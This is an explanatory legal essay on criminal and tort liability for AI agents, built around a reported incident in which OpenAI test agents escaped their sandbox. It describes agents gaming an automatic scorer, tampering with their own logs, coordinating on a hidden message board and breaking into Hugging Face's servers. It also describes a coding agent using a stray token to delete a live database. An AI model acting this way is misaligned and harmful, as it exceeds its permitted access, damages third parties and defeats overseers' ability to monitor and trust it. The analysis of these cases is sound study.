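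## Is it a crime when an AI agent breaks in unprompted?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the AI hosting company, though nobody had asked them to go there. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a human who did the same would almost certainly face charges under the CFAA. But most computer crimes require intention or knowledge, and it is hard to find a person who had either in this case.

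### The intrusion into Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software to find a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards that keep its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, because they would have hidden what the models could do. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI told the models to hack, but did not tell them to leave the test or break into another company's servers.

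OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and some began searching other companies' systems for help with the test. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated at OpenAI's request, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

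The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the state's civil suit against OpenAI, says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 actions. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they reached a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

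OpenAI at first said that the agents broke in to get the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce the answers, and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions. None of this helped them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to get around.

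Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and, according to the legal news site Above the Law, contacted law enforcement. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems led its security team to the agents, and on 21 July the company publicly took responsibility.

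Other developers then reported similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed its old test records and found that its models had broken into three organisations, two of which had not noticed. According to the technology blog Techdirt, some of the prompts had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for a model getting online during a test and hacking another company, and that Google made a similar disclosure. In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). According to the California complaint, OpenAI has admitted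 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

### Which offences need intention?

The several offences in the CFAA and the two main ones in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 require different states of mind about the intrusion and about the harm that follows.

| Offence | What the person does | State of mind about the act | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2) | Accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information | Intention | None required |
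| CFAA (a)(4) | Accesses a computer without authorization to further a fraud | Knowledge, with intent to defraud | None beyond the fraud |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A) | Sends a program or command that damages a computer | Knowledge | Intention |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Accesses a computer without authorization and causes damage | Intention | Recklessness |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C) | Accesses a computer without authorization and causes damage and loss | Intention | None required |
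| UK section 1 | Makes a computer do something in order to get at a program or data | Intention to get access, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised | None required |
| UK section 3 | Does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness about impairing a computer or data |

Paragraph (a)(5)(B) seems to fit the Hugging Face intrusion best. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggests that a prosecutor could use that paragraph against a company that tells a powerful model to exploit software, disables its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside. Such a company arguably disregards a known risk.

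Recklessness is enough only for the damage. The prosecutor must also prove that someone intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers without authorization. Paragraph (a)(5)(C) requires no particular state of mind about the damage, but it requires the same intentional access. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized.

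When Congress tightened the statute in 1986, it wanted to punish people who deliberately break into other people's files and spare those who access them by mistake or through carelessness. Someone who chose to break in can fairly be held responsible for damage he didn't intend, much as a burglar can for a vase he accidentally knocks over. That reasoning doesn't cover someone who never chose to break in.

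The statute also defines "damage" narrowly, as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Interfering with a server may qualify, but copying a dataset without changing it probably does not.

Cohen and colleagues rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread across university, government and military computers. He meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself far faster than he expected and crashed many of the computers. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the government had to prove he intended the access but didn't have to prove he intended the damage. The case shows that a person can access computers through a program that runs without further direction. But it doesn't help much against OpenAI, because Morris had written his program to get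 into computers he had no right to enter.

They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case in which Porsche's remote software update caused unintended damage. The court allowed the claim to proceed. But Porsche chose to send the update to those cars, whereas OpenAI did not choose to send anything to Hugging Face.

### The same facts in England

If the test had run in London, the researcher who started it would probably not have committed an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act. She did make a computer perform a function, intending the agents to access programs and data, and that intent need not be directed at any particular computer. But section 1 also requires that the access she intended was unauthorised and that she knew it was. She intended the agents to attack test software that OpenAI had provided for the purpose, and that was authorised.

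Section 3 adds recklessness but, like the American statute, applies it only to the harm. A defendant can be reckless about whether a computer will stop working properly, but must know that the act is unauthorised. The section treats causing an act as doing it, so a court might well find that the researcher, by starting the test, did what the agents did to Hugging Face. But she did not know about the act, so she did not know it was unauthorised.

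Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) therefore suggests that the legislation may have a gap, because Parliament has not clearly decided whether, or when, it should be a crime to carelessly release a system that then does this kind of harm. The firm adds that the next organisation in OpenAI's position will find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

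### Could a court find the missing mind elsewhere?

A person can commit a crime through someone who doesn't know what is going on, whom lawyers call an innocent agent. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the poison reached the baby in a way she had not planned. US federal law has a similar rule: a person who wilfully causes someone else to do a criminal act is as guilty as if he had done it himself.

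This doctrine easily covers a thief who tells an AI agent to get money out of a bank and leaves the method to the agent. A prosecutor may not need it, since a person who uses a tool to commit a crime commits it directly. Either way, the thief wanted the theft, and it does not matter that the agent found a route he hadn't thought of. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, resemble a mother who hands over what she believes to be real medicine, so there is no guilty mind to which the doctrine could apply.

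Knowledge is easier to establish than intention, because a court can treat someone who deliberately avoids the truth as knowing it. The US Supreme Court set out the test for this wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so recklessness is not enough.

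A prosecutor could point to some evidence of wilful blindness. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using the unofficial message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. It also says that it had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But leaving a monitor off counts as wilful blindness only if somebody did it to avoid finding out. OpenAI describes a gap in its coverage, and nothing public so far shows that anyone had that motive.

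Repeated incidents may change this. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might behave this way. This argument is persuasive about awareness of the risk, which would matter a great deal for an offence of recklessness, but less persuasive about knowledge of any particular break-in. A bus company knows that its drivers will injure somebody over the next ten years, but it does not knowingly injure the particular cyclist whom one of them hits.

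The company might have known enough even if no single employee did. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report such withdrawals and did not. A federal appeals court allowed the jury to add up what different employees knew, so the bank could not escape liability by dividing that knowledge among them.

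OpenAI's knowledge was similarly divided. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in May. In early July a different group dealt with an outage that the agents had caused, removed leaked login credentials and let testing resume, but the group's leaders did not understand the significance of the message board. Together, these facts suggest that the company knew its agents were getting around their restrictions. They do not show that it knew about the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. The doctrine is also contested. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, the D.C. Circuit refused to treat the combined knowledge of innocent employees as proof of a company's guilty state of mind.

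### The agents' own reasoning

The agents left a better record in what they wrote. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but then cited the goal of finding a solution. Another noted that its task did not cover real companies' systems and paused, then continued after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that breaking into the servers was "clearly unethical".

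If an employee had written the first two notes, a prosecutor would read them to the jury. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made this point to a Senate subcommittee in September, saying that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment that includes a confession.

The comparison is effective, but it adds guilty employees, who are missing when an AI agent breaks in unprompted. US law makes a company criminally liable when an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, so a few guilty employees would be enough to convict OpenAI. An AI agent can't commit a crime, just as it can't commit a tort, so the company can't be held liable for the agent's act in this way. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent may do something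 intentionally, its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

A court could avoid deciding what the agents intended by adopting Ayres and Balkin's presumption that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. A program has no liberty to protect, but a criminal trial could send the humans behind it to prison, and the presumption would relieve the prosecutor of most of the work of proving the case against them.

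Judging a developer's state of mind by its agents' reasoning would also have odd results. Anthropic had told some of its models that everything was simulated, so those models may well have "believed" that they were allowed to attack whatever they found. By that standard, OpenAI would have a guilty state of mind and Anthropic an innocent one, because a prompt Anthropic was responsible for contained an incorrect sentence. Developers would have a good reason to tell every agent that the world is a simulation. It is also unclear whose reasoning should count when there are 700 agents and some of them objected.

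### If only a person can access a computer

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the judges attributed the access to the user because the agent was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as the law firm Shumaker quotes them. In the Hugging Face case, no user wanted anything from Hugging Face. If a tool cannot count as accessing a computer and no person chose to do so, one could conclude that nobody accessed Hugging Face, even though 17,000 actions were recorded.

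That conclusion probably goes too far, since a company can also access a computer. OpenAI gave the agents their task, ran them on its own computers and wanted the test results, so it has more in common with the shopper than with Perplexity. A court could reasonably hold that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face through its agents, as the New Jersey judges held that Milton Packin drove his car through the cruise control.

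But this crime requires intent, which speeding did not. The shopper meant to reach a shop, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay in the sandbox. Treating the agent as only a tool therefore makes it easier to attribute the act but harder to attribute the state of mind, because a tool's apparent purpose cannot count as intention and no human had that purpose. The Ninth Circuit's ruling was narrow, so another court could still decide differently.

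The legal position would change as soon as a person found out what the agent was doing. If OpenAI's researchers had seen the break-in on 11 July and let the agents carry on, a jury could easily infer that they intended the access from then on. The builder whose agent breaks into another firm's server to get his invoices paid commits no offence if he didn't expect the break-in. But if he read the log, saw where the extra processing power came from and ran the agent again, a jury could easily infer intent there too. The law thus gives people some reason not to check what their agents do, and the doctrine of wilful blindness only partly corrects for this.

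The gap also affects the victim's civil claim under the CFAA, because the statute only lets people sue for harm that results from a violation. Hugging Face would have to prove the same intentional access as a prosecutor would, but on the balance of probabilities rather than beyond reasonable doubt. Cohen and colleagues see an opening for claims based on recklessness or foreseeability, but those claims would still require a violation. A negligence claim would not require proof of intentional access.

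A gap in criminal law may be deliberate. People who carelessly cause financial harm usually have to pay compensation but rarely go to prison. Legislators make exceptions where carelessness can do great damage, as with dangerous driving. But neither of these computer statutes makes it a crime to start a dangerous system without proper control.

### What prosecutors think

Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it can use if a company tested its AI agents recklessly. If an agent got loose and did substantial damage, the department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current statute. Raj thinks it would be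 "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies meant the hacks to happen.

Bailey and Raj seem to be right about the statute, because nobody has explained how recklessness in testing becomes intentional access. Zweiback may still be right that the conduct was reckless. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that a paper about ExploitGym, with authors from OpenAI among others, had warned of something similar in May. An earlier OpenAI model had captured 210 of the hidden answers, but 90 of these did not count because it had used flaws other than the assigned ones. That is less serious than attacking another company, but it shows agents ignoring the intended route. However, OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws.

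The FBI has shown little interest in prosecuting accidents. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but could not punish people who lawfully build something that a criminal then alters. His remarks don't address this case, in which a company lawfully built something and no criminal was involved. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department has no plans to regulate AI but will investigate anyone associated with it who breaks criminal law. The FBI had announced no investigation when Tucker reported these remarks on 24 September.

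In June, President Trump had already signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors may give such cases more attention because of the order, but it cannot change what they have to prove.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would change the law. The day before, Hawley chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where he argued that agents are products and that those who make them recklessly should be responsible when the agents crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

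The bill would amend the CFAA. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 summarises its provisions in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Both the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said that executives could go to jail.

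The rule for developers would fill most of the gap, because it applies even if no one intended the access. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did so. The case would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. A prosecutor could cite OpenAI's own finding that, in a later version of the test, its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems when they ran with the standard ChatGPT setup. OpenAI would reply that it had to remove safeguards to learn what the models could do, and that it had relied on a sandbox.

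The rule for operators is harder to interpret. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan more simply, as liability for "reckless deployment". If recklessness by the operator is enough, the builder could be guilty for giving an untested agent free use of his computer. If he has to know that the agent will cause harm, he is probably not guilty. If the agent has to be reckless, a court would again have to ask about software's state of mind.

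Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China. Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to treat all technologies alike. That objection seems weak, since Congress could make it an offence to recklessly release any program that breaks into computers, whether or not it uses AI.

The standard of fault is a more serious concern. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and prison sentences for negligence are unusual, especially when only money or data is at stake. Nearly every developer of an advanced model knows that it can hack, so this element would rule out almost nobody, and guilt would depend on what a jury considers reasonable in a field without settled standards. The threat of prosecution might also discourage companies from publishing reports as frank as OpenAI's, which contains much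 of the evidence against the company.

Ohm would rely more on civil law. He told the senators that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability when such an attack leads to serious injury or death. Strict liability would not require proof of a guilty mind, but it also would not carry the possibility of prison, which Murphy considers important.

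Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. LaCasse wrote on 2 October that they had announced plans to do so, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had already introduced it. It was still a bill on 25 November, when Lopez (2026) described it in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if it doesn't pass before early January 2027.

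## When are developers, deployers and users liable for their own fault or product?

Someone can be careless in building, releasing, instructing or monitoring an AI agent without meaning it to break into anything. A negligence claim is based on that person's conduct, so the claimant doesn't have to show that the agent committed a tort or that anyone intended an intrusion. The gaps in vicarious liability and in the hacking statutes therefore don't defeat the claim.

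Much depends on this route in the United States. The White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

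### Duty and breach

In the cold-store example, an ice-cream maker's agent switched off the freezers and ruined $100,000 worth of a neighbour's fish, although everyone had been careful. Suppose instead that the manager could have fitted a lock to stop any software from letting the freezers warm up, but neglected to.

The company probably owed its neighbour a duty of care. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause by managing their property without ordinary care, according to an analysis of a recent AI bill prepared for the state legislature. English judges are more reluctant to require anyone to protect a stranger from harm done by somebody else. But the company itself put the agent in charge of the shared controls, so a court could treat this as harm the company caused. The fish are also physical property, so the usual bar on claims for purely financial loss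 does not apply.

Whether the company breached its duty depends on what a reasonable company would have done. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore, Judge Learned Hand expressed the question as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

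B < P × L

If the lock costs $200 a year and the chance of losing the fish is one in 50 a year, the expected loss of $2,000 a year exceeds the cost of the lock, so the company should have bought it. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, and the company could only have guessed at the chance of loss.

The agent's developer can estimate the risk better than the ice-cream maker can. A fault that ruins the stock of one store in a thousand each year will probably never affect the ice-cream maker, but a developer with 10,000 such customers would see about ten cases a year. A court could therefore expect more of the developer, at least once reports come in. An ordinary user can't inspect the model and can take few precautions, though she can read a warning before she clicks "allow".

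Following industry practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost two barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The claimant may struggle to identify the careless act. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as they did in *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), when a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The inference was strong because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. It is much weaker for AI agents, which make strange mistakes even when everyone has taken care.

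### Would the precaution have helped?

The claimant must also prove that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken care. If a missing safeguard would have cut the probability of an accident from p₀ to p₁, the chance that it would have prevented a given accident is roughly (p₀ − p₁)/p₀. A safeguard that would have cut the risk by 40% would probably not have prevented the accident, so the claimant loses even if leaving it out was careless.

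This can be easier to prove for AI agents than for humans, because an engineer can rerun an agent in the same situation many times, with and without a safeguard. In a later test, OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT setup made its agents over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems. If that result holds, the formula above implies that the setup would have prevented about 99% of such intrusions. The figure covers the whole setup, so it doesn't show which safeguard mattered. The defendant also usually controls the model and the logs that the claimant would need to run her own test.

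### What must be foreseeable?

The defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but need not have been able to foresee how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, and a lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them.

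The Court of Appeal took a narrower view in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A worker let a cover slip into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later the cover reacted chemically, and the liquid erupted and burned another man. The judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, which someone might have foreseen, and the injured man lost. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and the outcome seems to depend on how broadly a judge describes the danger.

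The same problem arises with the intrusion at Hugging Face. It would have been hard to predict that some 700 agents would coordinate through a hidden message board to learn how a scorer worked, but much easier to predict that agents told to hack might get into a computer outside the test. The broader description seems right, because a break-in of that kind was one of the dangers the sandbox was there to prevent.

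The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of this part of the law, limits liability to harm from the risks that made the conduct careless. If a hunter hands a child a loaded gun and she drops it on her toe, he isn't liable for her injury, because the risk that made his conduct careless was that she would shoot someone.

This limit could protect the builder who told an agent to get his invoices paid. He may have been careless to let it send emails he hadn't read, but the obvious risk of doing so was that it would insult or defame somebody. If the agent instead breaks into another firm's server, he has a fairly good defence. The developer's defence is weaker if it knew that its agents look for ways around obstacles.

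### Can software break the chain of causation?

A later event, called an intervening or superseding act, can be so important that the law no longer treats the defendant's carelessness as a cause of the harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that the clearest example is a free, deliberate and informed human act. If a homeowner carelessly leaves a ladder outside and a burglar uses it to climb into the house next door, the burglar's decision may relieve the homeowner of liability.

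Even a deliberate human act doesn't always have this effect. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on an island training exercise escaped at night while their supervisors were allegedly asleep. They took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable to the second yacht's owner, because the offenders could be expected to try to leave the island by boat. Lord Reid said that, for liability, their act must at least have been very likely.

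An AI agent isn't a person, so its choice shouldn't count as a free human act. Courts would do better to treat it like the behaviour of an animal or a machine that the defendant set in motion, which breaks the chain of causation only if it is extraordinary. Treating the agent as a tool therefore helps the victim in negligence, although it makes intention harder to find. If courts treated agents as responsible actors, developers would gain a defence they don't have now. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, similarly complains that the word "rogue" describes what an agent did without explaining how it got the power to do it.

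A person's deliberate act, such as a stranger hijacking an agent with prompt injection, can still break the chain of causation. American courts often hold the defendant liable anyway if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless, so a developer that ignored a known weakness to prompt injection would gain little by blaming the stranger. English judges are more reluctant to hold the defendant liable. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and damaged neighbouring buildings, and the House of Lords held that the owners weren't liable, partly because they didn't know that vandals had been getting in.

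### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has partly settled this question by statute. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). Because the bar covers defendants who used AI, it applies to customers as well as technology companies.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and reports that some developers had tried the defence. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, seems to have been thinking mainly of chatbots. Her *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) refers to cases where AI coaxed children into self-harm.

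AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable. The claimant must still prove every element of her claim, and a defendant may present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A developer could argue that the freezers failed because of a power cut, or that nobody could have expected a scheduling agent to gain control of them. But it could not argue that the agent's own decision relieves everyone else of liability.

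These arguments can be hard to separate, because an agent's autonomy is often why nobody foresaw what it did. The most sensible reading is probably that a defendant may use the agent's unpredictability to show that the harm was unlikely, but may not treat the agent as the responsible party. Even the permitted argument would be of little help to a company that knew its agent was unpredictable.

AB 316 also allows a defendant to present evidence of the comparative fault of other people and companies, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. If a jury finds a claimant 30% responsible for her own $100,000 loss, she recovers $70,000.

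Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held PocketOS's live database. If PocketOS sued in California, the developers couldn't blame the agent, but they could ask why the company had left such a powerful token where an agent could find it. PocketOS could reply that a coding agent shouldn't use whatever credentials it comes across.

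### Entrusting and supervising

A person who lends a car to a drunk friend is liable for his own carelessness in lending it, which American lawyers call negligent entrustment. In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), the Vermont Supreme Court extended the rule beyond lenders. A woman had paid for her grandnephew's car although she knew he had no licence and had repeatedly failed his driving test. The court held that both she and the seller could be liable for the crash he caused.

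The rule easily covers a developer that keeps selling its agent to a customer it knows is a fraudster. It fits less well when someone gives an AI agent his passwords, because the rule is about entrusting things to an incompetent person, and the agent is software. The victim can instead argue that handing over the passwords was careless.

Negligent supervision has a similar complication. Many American courts hold an employer liable for poor supervision only if the employee committed a tort, and an AI agent can't commit one. Small children are a better comparison than employees. In *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), a boy of nearly four wandered out of his nursery school onto a road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. The House of Lords held the council liable for letting the boy get out, even though the boy himself could not have been negligent.

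Nobody can watch an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour, so reasonable supervision will usually mean limiting its access, setting alarms and making it stop before it does anything irreversible. In a negligence claim over the Hugging Face intrusion, it would be enough that a reasonable developer would have turned on the monitoring tools that OpenAI had left off. OpenAI's reason for leaving them off wouldn't matter, though it would in a criminal case based on wilful blindness.

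### When care is not enough

Donald Hawthorne of the law firm Carter Ledyard asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. American courts already impose strict liability for some activities of this kind, such as blasting with explosives. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it is not in common use.

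An agent that books hotels wouldn't qualify, because its risks are modest and many people use one. Testing hundreds of agents that can hack, with some of their safeguards removed, is a stronger candidate, because few companies do it and the danger comes from the abilities they are trying to measure. But the harm must be physical, so an intrusion that shuts down a hospital might count, while one that copies a dataset probably wouldn't.

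A court might also decide that care would have been enough to prevent the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on the shipper, because the leak seemed to result from carelessness, which negligence law could deter. Those suing OpenAI would face a similar difficulty, because showing that better monitoring would have prevented the attack would weaken their argument that testing such agents is dangerous however careful the tester is.

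The English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) sounds closer to the case of an agent that escapes its sandbox, but it probably wouldn't help a company whose data leaked from a rented server. In that case, a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and he was liable without personal fault because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped. The rule now protects only interests in land, and later judges have restricted it to extraordinary uses of land.

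### Is an AI agent a product?

Strict product liability applies to companies that sell a defective product. A bystander can usually claim too, so the owner of the fish might sue the agent's developer. This rule wouldn't apply to the ice-cream maker, which uses the agent but doesn't sell it.

American courts wrote the rule for tangible goods and disagree about whether it covers software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that advised judges on pretrial release wasn't a product under New Jersey law, partly because it supplied information and guidance. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after using a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in it rather than the ideas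 or expression it contained.

That distinction favours people harmed by an AI agent. An agent that deletes a database or switches off a freezer is not expressing an idea, so the comparison with a book is weak.

Claimants now often plead both fault-based and product liability. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads both strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

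If the software is a product, the claimant must show a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones. Copies of a model are normally identical, so this category will seldom help a claimant. To prove a design defect, the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed. California also lets a claimant show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

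One bad result doesn't prove that a design is bad. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 10,000, the claimant needs a comparison, which might be a rival agent that makes the same mistake once in 50,000 tasks at the same price. It will often be easier to criticise the system around the model, for example for lacking a spending limit or a confirmation step before deleting files. Such arguments would bring strict liability close to negligence, because the court would again be asking which precautions were worth their cost.

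An agent may also change after the sale, when the developer updates the model, a business trains it on its own records or a user connects it to a bank account. Under the traditional American rule, a seller is liable for a defective product only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. A developer could therefore avoid liability if a travel company's retraining caused the defect, but probably not if the developer had designed the model for customers to retrain and should have anticipated the problem.

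### The new European directive

The European Union has settled several of these questions in Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, unless it is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

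A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm it causes. A developer therefore gains little by arguing that its agent learned the dangerous behaviour by itself.

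The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. The travel company could be liable as a manufacturer if it retrains a model so heavily that it creates a new hazard. The developer could still be liable if the model itself was a defective component.

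Suppose a family asks its AI agent to tidy its photo collection, and the agent deletes the photos instead. The family sues the developer, which won't reveal its test records. If the family has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the family proves that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

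Another presumption covers technically complex cases. If the family still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its causal link to the damage, it need only show that the defect or link is likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A developer can also use the "development risk" defence, in countries that keep it, by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. An English case under the 1985 directive, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), suggests that the defence may not help much. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood was infected but couldn't test for it. The judge rejected the defence because the risk was known, even though nobody could tell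 which bags carried it. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its agents sometimes delete the wrong files couldn't use the defence just because it couldn't predict when they would.

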